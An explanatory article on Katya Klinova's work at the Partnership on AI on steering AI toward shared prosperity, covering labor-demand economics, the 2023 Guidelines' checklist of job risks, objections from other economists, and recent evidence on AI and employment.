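# Katya Klinova on steering AI toward shared prosperity

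## Klinova's work at the Partnership on AI and the economics behind it

Katya Klinova works on how artificial intelligence affects jobs, wages and economic development. She founded the AI and Shared Prosperity Initiative at the Partnership on AI (PAI), a non-profit that brings together technology companies, civil society groups, academics and media organizations. Klinova and her co-authors place part of the responsibility for AI's effects on workers on the companies that build and use it, while public discussion mostly focuses on how workers and governments should adapt. They think a company can form a reasonable idea of how a system will affect demand for workers before releasing it, and can change its plans if the effect looks bad.

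Klinova came to the subject through computing and development policy. She studied applied mathematics and computer science at Rostov State University in Russia, then took a master's degree in networks and data science. Aspen Digital's *Katya Klinova* lists the master's as a degree from Universidad Carlos III de Madrid, while the Partnership on AI's staff biography describes it as a joint degree with universities in Reading and Thessaloniki. At Google she held managerial posts in Chrome, Play, Developer Relations and Search, and worked on spreading the company's early AI-enabled services. She then took a master's in international development at Harvard, where she researched AI and growth in poorer countries. She also worked on a strategy for new technology in the UN Secretary-General's executive office. At PAI she headed the program on AI, labor and the economy, and was for a time Acting Director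 of Research and Programs.

Klinova was still at PAI in June 2023 and has since moved to the UN Secretary-General's Innovation Lab (also known as UN Global Pulse). Her biographies don't say when she moved, and they give different titles. Aspen Digital's profile has "Head of AI for Humanitarian and Development Action" in the heading but "Head of AI for Social and Humanitarian Action" in the text. OECD's *Katya Klinova* has "Head of Data and AI". The second Aspen title resembles the name of DISHA (Data Insights for Social and Humanitarian Action), a program for which UN Global Pulse lists her as strategy lead. DISHA aims to help relief agencies use AI on data from satellites, sensors and phones, for instance to find the areas a typhoon has hit hardest. The profiles are undated, so it is safest to say that she leads AI work at the Lab.

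### The AI and Shared Prosperity Initiative

While Klinova worked at PAI, its board included people from Amazon, Apple, DeepMind, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft, as well as the American Civil Liberties Union and the advocacy group PolicyLink. So employees of the companies whose behavior the Initiative hoped to change helped govern its host. This gave the Initiative a hearing at influential firms but made it somewhat less independent of them.

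PAI announced the Initiative in the summer of 2020 and soon appointed a steering committee of 23. PAI's *Welcoming The AI Shared Prosperity Initiative Steering Committee* lists the economists Daron Acemoglu of MIT and Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia; Damon Silvers of the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions; and Reema Nanavaty of India's Self Employed Women's Association. Members from industry included Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, Shakir Mohamed of DeepMind and Lama Nachman of Intel. PAI said it expected "productive disagreement" among them. The committee met nine times between September 2020 and April 2021.

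The Ford Foundation provided outside funding, approving $200,000 in December 2020 to give workers a voice in the direction of AI. A second grant, of $250,000, followed in October 2022, and a third of the same size ran from November 2024 to October 2026.

The committee's sessions informed the Partnership on AI's *Redesigning AI for Shared Prosperity* (2021), usually called the Agenda. Klinova led the work and wrote several chapters. Stephanie Bell, a research fellow at PAI, was lead editor and also wrote several, and Avital Balwit, Cullen O'Keefe and Rafael Proença wrote or contributed to others. The Agenda's main proposal was that AI companies adopt "shared prosperity targets", which are verifiable commitments to create good jobs and not destroy them. Companies might do so voluntarily or under pressure from regulators.

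The approach was modeled on carbon targets, a comparison the Agenda traces to a talk Acemoglu gave in October 2019. Klinova explained the reasoning at a seminar of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organization, which published the transcript as *Stephanie Bell and Katya Klinova on Redesigning AI for Shared Prosperity*. The climate is so complex that it is very hard to predict how one business decision will affect it, so people settled on emissions as a workable proxy. An economy is just as hard to predict, and she wanted an equally workable proxy for a product's effect on good jobs.

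Finding that proxy was the hard part, and the Agenda is mostly a list of open questions. Which observable measures capture an AI system's effect on employment and pay? Who should judge a company's progress, and what must the company disclose? How can a target be precise enough to stop a firm from selling surveillance software as help for workers? The Agenda also called for results broken down by race, gender, age, education and income, since a net gain in jobs can hide a loss for people without access to the new ones. Robert Seamans, a New York University economist who commented on the proposal at the seminar, pointed out that calling a target measurable is much easier than measuring it, and Klinova agreed.

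Two years of research followed, including economic modeling of labor demand and work with frontline workers in the United States, India and sub-Saharan Africa. This led to Partnership on AI's *Guidelines for AI and Shared Prosperity* (2023), which Klinova, Bell and their colleague Sonam Jindal wrote under the committee's guidance. The Guidelines offer a checklist for assessing an AI system and a set of recommended practices. They are more modest than what the Agenda envisioned, because they don't provide a unit for measuring effects on jobs the way tons of carbon measure emissions.

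Much of the diagnosis came from Acemoglu's research, and he also sat on the committee. Korinek sat on it too, advised the Initiative, helped draft the Agenda and later endorsed the Guidelines. He and Klinova wrote the Initiative's main theoretical paper together, for which he received financial support from the Initiative and she received it from Ford. Support for the Guidelines from people this involved is not an independent test of them, though their involvement doesn't count against the economics.

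### Labor demand, and what can offset a fall in it

Labor demand is how much work of a given kind employers want to buy at a given wage. When it falls, wages fall, employment falls, or both do. The Guidelines' central test of whether an AI system advances a group's prosperity is whether it raises demand for that group's labor, because most people in the world live mainly by selling their work. The Agenda adds that weak demand erodes bargaining power, so workers with few alternatives put up with unpredictable hours, poorer safety and closer surveillance.

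Labor demand alone does not capture job quality. In *AI and Shared Prosperity*, Klinova and Korinek (2021) imagine a technology that replaces 1 million good jobs with 3.5 million that pay the same but are precarious or dehumanizing. Although demand for labor rises, they would find it difficult to say this benefits workers. The Guidelines therefore consider job quality as well as the number of jobs, and they do not let growth in informal work make up for a loss of formal jobs.

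Economists say that AI complements a group of workers if demand for their labor rises when the AI gets cheaper, and substitutes for them if that demand falls. The same system can complement one group and substitute for another, so whether it complements workers depends on which workers are meant. Klinova and Korinek mention a technology that raises the returns to AI engineers but not to radiologists.

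Automation by definition takes tasks away from people, but it can also raise demand for labor. If the product becomes cheaper, customers may buy more of it, and the firm and its suppliers then need more staff. Customers who spend less on one product also have more money for others. Seamans cited research by the economists David Autor and Anna Salomons (2018) on past episodes of productivity growth, in which positive effects through final demand and suppliers outweighed the negative direct effect on labor. Klinova did not dispute the record. "We're not anti-automation," she replied, but she argued that economic conditions had changed too much for past gains to guarantee future ones.

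These offsets are stronger when the technology saves more. Acemoglu and his co-author Pascual Restrepo use the term "so-so technology" for machines that displace workers but raise productivity too little to create much new demand for labor elsewhere. On this account, such machines can be worse for workers than highly productive ones. The Agenda gives self-checkout kiosks and robotized customer support as examples. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a cashier costs a shop $20 an hour and a kiosk does the same work for $19. The cashier loses the job, and the shop has only $1 an hour to pass on to customers or spend elsewhere. A kiosk that cost $5 an hour would displace the same cashier but free $15, enough to support a good deal of work elsewhere.

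Technology can also create new tasks, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call reinstatement. Their 2019 study of the United States is the main empirical support for the Initiative's worry. Klinova and Korinek report that displacement and reinstatement roughly balanced in the four decades after the Second World War, but that displacement was much greater than reinstatement in the following three decades. Acemoglu, Restrepo and the Initiative forecast that AI will continue or accelerate this pattern, but the historical figures cannot establish whether it will. Even an overall balance would not help everyone. Klinova and Korinek note that if the new tasks require much more education than the old ones, they bring little or no relief to the people who lost the old ones.

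### Why augmenting workers does not by itself protect them

A common proposal for worker-friendly AI is to build systems that augment people, raising what each can produce in an hour, instead of systems that replace them. Klinova and Korinek think this is a better goal than building machines to match humans, but not a sufficient one. In their example, AI lets each worker produce 10% more per hour. The firm can then produce the same output with fewer people, so unless it sells more, it no longer needs some of its workers.

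The effect on employment depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases of a product rise when its price falls by one percent. Klinova and Korinek explain in words that employment holds up or grows if the firm cuts its price and customers respond strongly enough, and the dividing line is an elasticity of 1. The numbers below are an illustration added here, not taken from their paper.

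A hypothetical firm has 100 workers who each make 10 units an hour. Labor is its only cost, wages and hours stay the same, and the elasticity is a constant, *e*. AI raises each worker's output to 11 units an hour. The labor cost per unit falls to 1/1.1 of its old level, a drop of about 9.1%, and the firm passes the whole saving on in its price. Sales then grow by a factor of 1.1^*e*. Because each worker now makes 1.1 times as much, the firm needs 100 × 1.1^*e* / 1.1 workers, or 100 × 1.1^(*e*−1).

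| Elasticity *e* | Units sold per hour | Workers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (sales cannot grow) | 1,000 | about 91 |
| 0.5 | about 1,049 | about 95 |
| 1 | 1,100 | 100 |
| 2 | 1,210 | 110 |

The AI is the same in every row of the table, so the range from nine lost jobs to ten new ones comes only from differences in customer demand. (Klinova and Korinek say 10% fewer workers are needed when sales cannot grow; the exact figure is 9.1%, because making 1,000 units at 11 per worker takes just under 91 workers.) Groceries are near the top because people buy little more food when it gets cheaper. The paper describes grocery consumption as "quite inelastic".

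Employment also depends on the firm's pricing. If the firm passes on only half of the saving and keeps the rest as profit, the price falls by about 4.5%. With an elasticity of 2, it then needs almost exactly the 100 workers it began with, rather than 110. With an elasticity of 1, it needs about 95. Klinova and Korinek expect a firm in a competitive market to cut its price when its costs fall, and note that even a monopolist may do so, for example to keep its markup constant.

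The table simplifies the labor market in two ways. It holds wages fixed, so all of the adjustment appears as changes in jobs, when in practice some of it would appear as changes in pay. It also covers only one firm. A firm can have a high elasticity because it is taking customers from its competitors, in which case their job losses offset some of its new jobs.

The example also shows that the word "labor-saving" is ambiguous. In the ordinary sense, labor-saving AI lets an employer produce the same output with less human work, and any AI that raises output per hour does that. The Agenda reserves the word for technology that lowers the demand for labor across the economy, and calls the opposite "labor-using". AI that augments workers may turn out to be either. Klinova said at the seminar that applying the economist's definition requires knowing the outcome, but developers have to decide before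 they know it. Early research can lead to many different products, and one employer may use a product to make staff more productive while another uses it to monitor them.

Klinova distrusted "worker-augmenting" as a marketing claim because any company can make it. Software that raises output per hour by 10% may make workers more valuable to other employers, or it may get more out of them by tracking their movements and cutting their breaks.

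## The case for steering AI, and the case against it

Klinova's argument for steering AI starts from an observation in her 2021 paper with Korinek that people find unfair or opaque AI systems unacceptable, but often treat AI's threat to millions of livelihoods as an unavoidable effect of progress.

Klinova and Korinek trace the difference partly to ethics. Someone who judges conduct by rules may find nothing wrong with a product that complies with every rule but displaces millions of workers, while someone who judges by consequences will count the displacement against it. If disrupting the labor market is acceptable, workers must keep retraining and taxpayers must fund the safety net. Otherwise, the industry must consider jobs when it decides what to build.

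Klinova and Korinek compare job loss with pollution to argue for the industry's responsibility. A free market does not charge a company for the carbon it emits, so society bears the cost. Economists usually recommend a tax, but Klinova and Korinek think a company has a moral duty to cut its emissions even without one. Market prices also leave out the disrupted livelihoods, distressed communities and early deaths that can follow when a technology reduces demand for labor. They conclude that developers must take account of these harms themselves until regulation makes companies do so.

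Klinova has also made an argument that doesn't depend on the comparison. In *Responsible AI Economics with Katya Klinova & The Partnership on AI*, an interview on the podcast How AI Happens, she pointed out that companies promising AI that "benefits all" are promising progress without losers, which has rarely happened in economic history. She wants them to keep the promise and work out what it commits them to. This argument applies only to companies that have made the promise.

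### Is a lost wage like pollution?

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and is not reflected in the price. Suppose a factory saves $10 by releasing smoke that does $30 of damage to its neighbors. Society is $20 poorer, and the factory's savings are too small to fully compensate the neighbors.

Suppose a program does for $10,000 a year the work of a translator who earned $40,000, and the translator finds another job at $25,000. The translator loses $15,000 and the customers save $30,000, so the customers could compensate the translator in full and still be $15,000 ahead. Economists call the translator's loss a pecuniary externality, meaning one that works through prices. In a well-functioning market, they regard it as a transfer from one group to another rather than as waste, and governments can in principle compensate the losers.

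A fall in wages is not, by itself, a market failure like pollution. Klinova and Korinek's wording partly reflects this, since their complaint that prices ignore "distributive concerns" is about fairness. In *wtf is pro worker ai*, the economist Joshua Gans puts a similar challenge to other advocates of worker-friendly AI. He notes that economists identified fossil fuels as a problem because the market put no price on pollution, and he wants the advocates to show what the market fails to price in the case of AI.

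They have at least two answers. One is that job loss also hurts people who had no part in the employer's decision, such as the worker's family and other taxpayers. These costs do resemble pollution, though they may be much smaller than the lost wages.

The other answer comes from Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*. Some workers earn more than they could in their next-best job, and economists call the difference a rent. Suppose a worker earns $30 an hour but could earn only $20 elsewhere, and a machine can do the job for $25 an hour. The employer saves $5 an hour by automating, but the economy loses $5 because the machine uses $25 of resources to free labor worth $20. Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that firms do target automation at high-rent tasks, which would be inefficient regardless of whether it is fair.

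For the rest of the loss, the case for a duty on developers depends largely on whether governments will compensate the people who lose out. A company that holds back alone may also lose the business to a competitor, and the jobs would disappear anyway. In later work, Klinova looks at the pressures that make holding back costly.

### Four forces that favor labor-saving AI

In *Governing AI to Advance Shared Prosperity*, a chapter for the *Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, Klinova (2021) tries to explain why so much AI research aims to replace human work. She uses a framework from the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, in which four forces constrain any activity: law, markets, social norms and "architecture", meaning the built environment in which the activity takes place. Unlike norms, which influence only people who are aware of them, architecture affects everyone.

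Klinova relies on a 2020 study by Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Restrepo, who found that in the 2010s the United States taxed labor too heavily and capital too lightly, which led to more automation than was best for society. In a May 2021 Brookings interview, *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact on the Economy*, she put the effective tax rates at 25% on labor and around 5% on capital.

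Taxing labor more than capital can lead an employer to automate. In a simplified example, a person does a task for $100 before tax and software does it for $110. If taxes simply added 25% to the cost of the person and 5% to the cost of the software, the employer would pay $125 for the person and $115.50 for the software. It would choose the software, even though the software uses more resources. Real taxes on capital fall mostly on the income it earns, so the actual effect varies. Klinova accepts that the best tax rate on capital may still be lower than the rate on labor, but she objects to the size of the gap. She adds that low interest rates and barriers to migration also encourage automation.

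The tax argument is the strongest part of the chapter, because it identifies a distortion that economists can measure. It also helps her answer people who want the government to stay out of innovation, because tax policy already influences what companies build. But fixing the distortion is a task for legislators, and a developer can do little about it.

To check companies' claims that their AI augments people, Klinova would require them to disclose how it affects labor and to include independent surveys of the workers who use it. Governments could then refuse to buy from companies that don't disclose this.

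Klinova's discussion of norms covers what AI researchers admire. She quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that the field has always aimed at human-level or superhuman AI. She also considers the influence of *Star Trek*. Amit Singhal, who ran Google Search until 2016, wanted it to work like the *Star Trek* computer he had dreamed of. In the series, devices called replicators make almost anything for free and nobody needs to work, but Klinova points out that it includes very little about the policies that let everyone share in this abundance.

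Benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare systems, make trying to match humans a routine part of AI research. SuperGLUE, a test of English comprehension, had a "human baseline" of 89.8, and the best system in 2021 scored 90.4. Researchers gain prizes and prestige by beating such baselines. Klinova would like more tests of how well people and AI perform together, and government-funded challenges to make those tests prestigious. She also thinks it matters that companies have more computing power than universities and hire most new AI researchers. In the US and Canada, the share of new AI PhDs going into industry rose from 44.4% in 2010 to 65% in 2019.

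The evidence on norms and benchmarks is weaker than the evidence on taxes. Klinova acknowledges that a system that matches people at some task can still complement them. Acemoglu and colleagues describe a Chinese delivery platform whose hearing-impaired couriers got worse reviews because the job required them to phone customers. The platform added a tool that converts speech to text and text to speech, and the gap in reviews closed. Speech recognition is one of Klinova's examples of a field that pursues human-level performance, and in this case it made workers more valuable.

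### Pro-worker AI

Acemoglu and colleagues published their paper in February 2026 through the Hamilton Project, an economic policy program at the Brookings Institution. They call a technology "pro-worker" if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable. Brookings' *Building pro-worker AI*, a summary of the paper, divides technologies into five types. Technology that creates new tasks for people is always pro-worker, and automation never is. The other three types may or may not be pro-worker: tools that make workers better at their existing tasks, improvements to existing machines, and tools that let less expert people do expert work. This is close to Klinova and Korinek's view that augmenting workers does not guarantee they benefit.

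Gans finds the definition unhelpful. A tool that spreads expertise may lower the pay of existing experts, but so does education, and nobody thinks universal literacy was bad for workers. Klinova's approach, which looks at demand for a particular group's labor, works better in such cases. It can show that a diagnostic tool helps nurse practitioners and hurts doctors, although it doesn't determine whose interests should come first.

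The main disagreement with Klinova is over who is responsible for making AI work well for workers. According to the Brookings summary, this is "not the responsibility of individual firms", and the paper proposes nine directions for public policy. One is to bring the taxes on hiring and training closer to those on equipment and software. Another is to use public spending on health care and education to support AI that helps staff. The government has leverage in health care because public insurance paid for 43% of the $4.9 trillion that the US spent on it in 2023. The paper also calls for stronger antitrust enforcement and for legal rights over expertise that companies use to train AI.

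Public policy binds competitors as well, so a careful company doesn't lose out to a careless one, but voluntary restraint can start before any law passes. The two approaches are compatible, and Klinova's chapter calls for policy changes too.

### The growth objection

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, responded to the pro-worker paper in August 2026 with *Labor-Displacing Technology Is Good for Labor*. The response does not discuss Klinova, but much of it would apply to her position. It argues that living standards rise largely because people learn to produce the same things with less labor. If fewer electricians can install the same amount of cable, the others can do something else, and society produces more overall. On this view, a policy that favors existing skills would have favored better hand tools over tractors.

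ITIF also argues that many jobs are hard and unpleasant, and that people are better off when machines do them. It says displacement is usually temporary, citing US government figures on workers who lost jobs they had held for at least three years. About 66% of these workers were working again, as were 74.5% of those aged 25 to 54. Most of those who found full-time work earned at least as much as before. ITIF adds that a country that suppresses such technology will lose investment and jobs to countries that don't.

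Farming shows how an economy can lose most of its jobs and still prosper. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) points out that 80% to 90% of American workers were in agriculture in the 18th century, and less than 2% are today. Income per worker is now about 25 times higher, and labor still receives about two-thirds of national income. Machines made farm goods so cheap that spending moved to things that still needed people. Corn costs about 10 cents a pound at the farm, but corn chips cost 20 to 40 times as much, largely because of the work needed to process, transport and sell them. The essay concludes that if AI is going to outperform people at a task, workers should hope it does so by a wide margin.

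Klinova accepts much of this. She told Brookings that she was "definitely not calling to ban automation", only trying to "tip the scale" away from excessive automation. She and AI Frontiers both worry about so-so technology. This narrows their disagreement with ITIF to whether companies already have good reasons to choose the productive kind of automation. The evidence on taxes and rents suggests that sometimes they don't.

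The growth objection is still strong against crude forms of steering. A general tax on automation would discourage inventions as useful as the tractor along with ones like the self-checkout kiosk, and it is hard to tell them apart in advance. But by ITIF's figures, about a quarter of displaced workers aged 25 to 54 were without a job. Those figures also come from a labor market in which other employers were hiring, so they would be a poor guide if AI displaced people in many occupations at once.

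### Sharing the income instead

Another objection is that jobs are the wrong thing to protect. Suppose a machine can do for $1 an hour what a person does for $20. Society could pay the person $15 an hour to do nothing and still save $4, so keeping the job is an expensive way to provide an income. If AI can eventually do most work this cheaply, it would seem better to let it do so and share the proceeds through taxes and a basic income, which would give people free time as well as money.

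Many technology leaders have held a version of this view. Klinova's chapter cites a survey of 600 American technology founders and executives, published in 2019, in which 62.1% chose "Don't Regulate and Do Redistribute" as the best description of their position.

Klinova supports a basic income as a floor but doubts that redistribution is enough on its own. Her most vivid example, San Francisco's homelessness despite rising public spending, is weak evidence because a city's homelessness budget doesn't test basic income. Her better argument is political. If a small elite controls most of the economy's productive capacity and everyone else lives on transfers, it isn't clear that democracy would be stable, and few countries have experience of such an arrangement. She argues that, historically, the winners have rarely shared power and wealth without a long struggle. AI Frontiers describes one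 such struggle, in which English farm laborers rioted in 1830 after threshing machines took their winter work. The unrest added to the pressure for the voting reform of 1832, which began to enfranchise the middle class.

Lost wages are harder to replace across borders. In a summary of her chapter, Klinova (2023) notes that even a government able to replace its own citizens' wages could deny the money to foreigners, and that this would be acceptable under prevailing norms. A person in another country could lose a job to American software and have no claim on American tax revenue. She wants good jobs to remain plentiful until the world has found another reliable way to provide income, dignity and status.

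These are good reasons not to count on redistribution. But her own proposals also need political support, and a government too weak to tax AI companies may be too weak to reform the taxes that favor automation. Voluntary action by companies avoids that problem but is likely to be limited where it costs them money.

Klinova and Korinek allow in their 2021 paper that replacing all labor with machines might bring far greater shared prosperity. If that prospect came close, they write, developers would have a duty to devise ways of sharing the gains that don't depend on paying people for work. They present steering as a policy for the short and medium run, while most people still live by their labor. Its value therefore depends on how AI is affecting labor demand now and on how long that period will last.

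### Is AI lowering the demand for labor?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites national studies from Denmark and the United States that have so far found no discernible relationship between AI exposure or adoption and overall employment. The evidence for young workers is different.

Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, used the US government's monthly household survey to compare the first half of 2023 with the first half of 2026. They estimated each occupation's exposure, meaning how much of its work AI could do, at successive stages from before chatbots to AI agents. They then checked whether occupations whose exposure rose more did worse. Total employment in these occupations did not fall, but the number of workers under 30 fell by about 8% for every additional 12 points of exposure on a 100-point scale.

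The decline was concentrated among young people without a college degree and came mostly from office and customer service jobs. Unemployment among young people who had worked in these occupations did not rise, which suggests that employers hired fewer newcomers rather than laying people off. Meanwhile, college graduates aged 30 to 49 gained full-time jobs in the same occupations.

Stanford researchers found a similar pattern in payroll data. In November 2025, they estimated a 16% relative decline in employment for workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations (Tawil, *The AI Labor Debate*, 2026). An August 2026 update put the gap at 19% and found no widespread displacement (listed in the references of *The Capability Transfer*, 2026).

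Researchers disagree about whether AI is the cause. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) dates the start of the deterioration too early for chatbots to explain it. Others point to remote work. Dominski and colleagues found no such decline from 2017 to 2022, and at least half of the recent decline remained after they accounted for remote work, but they don't claim to have shown that AI caused it.

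These employment figures do not show the economy-wide fall in labor demand that Klinova fears. They fit better with her warning that a stable total can hide losses for people with less education. She also said in 2021 that the damage might appear in wages and labor's share of income before it appeared in unemployment, and employment studies cannot rule that out.

### How long will people live mainly by their work?

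Acemoglu and colleagues think that AI able to exceed all human capabilities is a long way off. They argue that present systems are too unreliable to take over most expert work and are more useful as collaborators. The Remote Labor Index directly tests part of this claim. It gives AI agents real freelance projects that can take a professional several days, and counts how often the result is at least as good as the professional's.

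When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. By March 2026 the best score was 4.17%, which Tawil cited as support for people who expect AI to change work over decades. In November 2026 Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, about 16 times the best score 13 months earlier.

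The argument that AI must remain a collaborator because it can't complete complex projects alone is much weaker than it was in February 2026. But the best agent still fails on more than half of the projects, and the index covers only work that a freelancer can do remotely. It has no bearing on nursing or construction, and little on jobs that depend on knowing a particular workplace and its people. Employers also take time to reorganize around a new technology, which may be one reason total employment in exposed occupations has held up.

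Most people will probably still depend on wages for some years, so AI's effect on jobs is still worth influencing. But AI is improving so fast that it is risky to plan only for that period. Developers who accept Klinova and Korinek's argument would also have reason to start working now on how to share the gains from AI if paid work declines.

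## Judging an AI system's effect on jobs: the 2021 questions and the 2023 Guidelines

Klinova helped develop two methods that developers can use to work out how an AI system will affect jobs. With the seven questions in her 2021 paper with Korinek, they can trace how a system changes the demand for labor across the economy. The checklist in the 2023 Guidelines also covers job quality, and it comes with rules about what a company should do when it finds a risk.

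### Seven questions about labor demand

Klinova and Korinek wrote their questions for people with no training in economics. Their main example is a customer service chatbot that answers customers by text or voice in place of a human agent. They based their answers on reasoning rather than data, and wrote them before ChatGPT was released.

1. *Which workers will the system displace, and where?* Customer service agents, with major centers in the United States, India and the Philippines. Most have formal jobs with predictable hours and pay.
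2. *Which workers will it create demand for, and where?* Engineers who customize and maintain the chatbot, plus salespeople and managers. Most of these jobs require a degree and cluster in a few places. There will probably be fewer of them than of the lost jobs, because one chatbot company can serve many clients.
3. *Will customers buy more of the company's product, and will it then hire more people?* Perhaps somewhat. Cheaper support may let the company cut its prices. It may also offer help where it offered none before, such as in a pop-up on its website, but this would create little extra work for human agents.
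4. *What happens to suppliers?* They sell the company fewer workstations and less office space. If its sales grow, it buys more of its other inputs.
5. *What happens to competitors?* They may lose customers to the cheaper company and cut staff.
6. *What happens to activities that go with the product, as cream goes with coffee?* Nothing significant in this case.
7. *How will wages adjust?* Displaced agents compete for other jobs, which pushes down the pay of less-skilled workers. AI engineers earn more, and so do the company's owners.

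Klinova and Korinek conclude that the chatbot is likely to increase inequality.

Their other example, a driverless vehicle that delivers groceries, comes out somewhat better. It displaces couriers, who are often gig workers with unpredictable earnings, but it creates jobs assembling orders in the store. Those jobs need similar skills, so many couriers could take them. The vehicle also replaces the unpaid work of households that do their own shopping, so stores may need more people to assemble orders than there were couriers. Klinova and Korinek still expect some income to shift from less-skilled workers to AI engineers.

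Whether the chatbot lowers the total demand for labor depends on the size of each effect, which the questions don't measure. As with the firm of 100 workers described earlier, the price elasticity of demand can determine whether the company ends up with fewer employees or more. Even if it ends up with more, the new jobs may not suit the former agents, and some of the company's added sales may have come from competitors. An assessor who can't estimate the elasticity can't tell which case applies, so the method requires more knowledge of economics than Klinova and Korinek intended.

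### The Guidelines' signals and rules

The Partnership on AI's Guidelines list 10 signals of opportunity and 18 signals of risk. One opportunity signal is that a system may create new paid tasks, and another is that it may help people with disabilities to work. Many of the risk signals concern the quality of work (its pace, schedules, breaks and surveillance), which the 2021 questions do not cover.

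An assessor marks each signal on the list as present unless the likelihood of that effect is zero. The assessor then records who would gain and who would lose, by skill, place and demographic group, and repeats the exercise for upstream and downstream markets.

Under the signal for lost tasks, PAI considers a system worth attention if it eliminates more than 10% of a job's tasks, weighted by their importance to the final output. Suppose writing up calls takes 20% of an agent's day but has a weight of only 5%. Software that only writes up calls stays below the threshold. If routine requests have a weight of 40%, a chatbot that handles half of them eliminates 20% of the job by weight and exceeds the threshold. These weights are invented, and PAI doesn't explain how to set real ones.

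In the Guidelines, PAI rejects the idea of a "net benefit," in which benefits offset risks, because the people who gain are usually not the people who lose. It wants a company to work with the affected workers to plan a response to every risk, starting with the most severe. Severity, a term PAI takes from the UN's principles on business and human rights, depends on how grave the harm is, how many people it affects and how hard it is to undo. The company can remove the risk, reduce it or compensate people. If no response would work, PAI sees a strong argument for changing the plans. A risk signal does not rule a system out, but PAI considers the risks unjustified if the system shows no opportunity signal.

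The Guidelines also recommend 15 practices for organizations that create AI and 17 for those that use it. The lists overlap heavily, and both include assessing systems early and often, paying outside contributors to the assessment, and letting workers opt out of data collection. Creators should also build systems that complement low-paid workers, and ask their customers to follow the Guidelines. Organizations that use AI should stay neutral if workers want to form a union, and share productivity gains with staff. PAI calls the lists "starter sets" and acknowledges that they rest partly on theories nobody has yet put into practice.

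The chatbot clearly fits three risk signals and may fit a fourth:

- **RS1, eliminating core tasks.** Answering customers is the main thing an agent does.
- **RS2, moving tasks to worse-paid or unpaid labor.** PAI gives automated customer support as an example, because customers end up doing work that staff used to do.
- **RS7, using training data without consent or compensation.** A developer may have trained the chatbot on recordings and keystrokes of the agents it will replace.
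- **RS12, making work harder.** If the chatbot takes the easy requests, the remaining agents spend more of their day on difficult ones and may burn out.

The chatbot also offers opportunities, such as cheaper service and new engineering jobs. The 2021 method counts these toward the overall result, but under the Guidelines the company still has to respond to each risk. It could pay agents for their recordings, pay more for harder calls, and retrain or compensate people who lose their jobs. PAI leaves the choice of responses to the company and the workers it consults.

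### What frontline workers said

The Guidelines' preference for automating non-core tasks comes partly from research with workers. In *AI and Job Quality*, Bell (2022) studied 20 customer service agents in India, 17 warehouse workers in the United States, and 41 data annotators, who label images and video for training AI, in a sub-Saharan African country. All 78 kept diaries about AI in their jobs between November 2021 and March 2022, and the researchers also interviewed 47 of them.

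Agents in India liked software that logged callers' details, because less typing meant less strain on their eyes and hands. They felt more in control when their employer let them ignore the software's advice than when they had to follow it. Several wished they had a tool to warn them when the next caller was angry. Some American warehouse workers took pride in making fewer errors with AI's help. But one described software that timed her throughout her shift, and she and others said they gave up safe lifting techniques to keep pace.

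The annotators' experience complicates PAI's distinction. They used to trace the outlines of objects by hand, sometimes through hundreds of video frames, and some saw this as a craft. Then new software did much of the tracing, and the annotators fixed its mistakes. Tracing looks like a core task, yet a strong majority preferred working with the software, mostly because it was faster and less tedious. The Guidelines cite a different study, by Valentine and Hinds (2022), for the claim that automating core tasks lowers job satisfaction.

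Bell's study is good evidence that the same kind of software can help or harm workers depending on how managers use it, but the sample is too small and selective to show how common either result is. The annotators' employer had built the tools and forwarded the invitation to take part, although PAI kept individual answers from the company. These annotators were also testing the software without the strict targets their colleagues had. Because everyone in the study was working with AI, it provides little evidence about people who had lost their jobs to it.

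### Can gains make up for losses?

The 2021 method adds up gains and losses in labor demand, while the Guidelines forbid using gains to excuse losses. The two are compatible as long as the total covers only one group of workers. If a tool shortens each call but brings in so many more calls that a company needs more call-center agents, demand for agents has risen. But if agents lose work and engineers gain it, the agents' loss still needs a response. Klinova and Korinek also distinguish between such groups, since they ask about the skills and location of the workers affected.

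In a note on consumer benefits, PAI weighs one group's gain against another's loss, which the ban on "net benefit" seems to exclude. It cites American tire tariffs that cost consumers about $900,000 for every job saved, and finds it implausible that the jobs were worth so much. The Guidelines make most sense if a large benefit can justify releasing a system but doesn't remove the duty to help the people it harms. This reading doesn't settle what to do when the benefit is large and no remedy works. PAI says that how large consumer benefits must be to justify job losses is a political question.

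One of the opportunity signals comes close to the single measure the 2021 Agenda was looking for. PAI treats the share of a company's revenue that goes to workers' pay and benefits, excluding top executives, as a very strong signal. If AI keeps the share steady or raises it, that points to shared prosperity, and a falling share points to harm. But the share can fall even when workers earn more. If AI doubles a company's revenue from $100 million to $200 million, and pay for the same staff rises from $50 million to $80 million, their share falls from 50% to 40%, although they earn 60% more.

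### General-purpose models and the million-dollar threshold

PAI designed the Guidelines for all AI systems, but the rule of marking every signal whose likelihood isn't zero works best for a narrow product. For a general-purpose model, the rule means marking nearly every signal. One employer could use the model to answer calls, another to monitor staff, and a third to estimate the lowest wage an applicant would accept. The model could also raise productivity and help people work in a language they don't speak well. The main exceptions are signals about how the developer made the system, such as whether the affected workers asked for it.

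A list with almost everything marked doesn't help a developer choose between two models. The developer has to rely on the ranking by severity, which requires some idea of how large each effect will be. The checklist is more useful to an employer with a particular use in mind. Developers can still limit harmful uses through license terms and by vetting customers, and PAI recommends both.

PAI also wants companies to publicly disclose severe risks to jobs. It says each company should set its own thresholds for disclosure and review them regularly. As an illustration, PAI suggests covering any system that cost more than $1 million in computing and data work to train, or that is expected to return more than ten times the investment.

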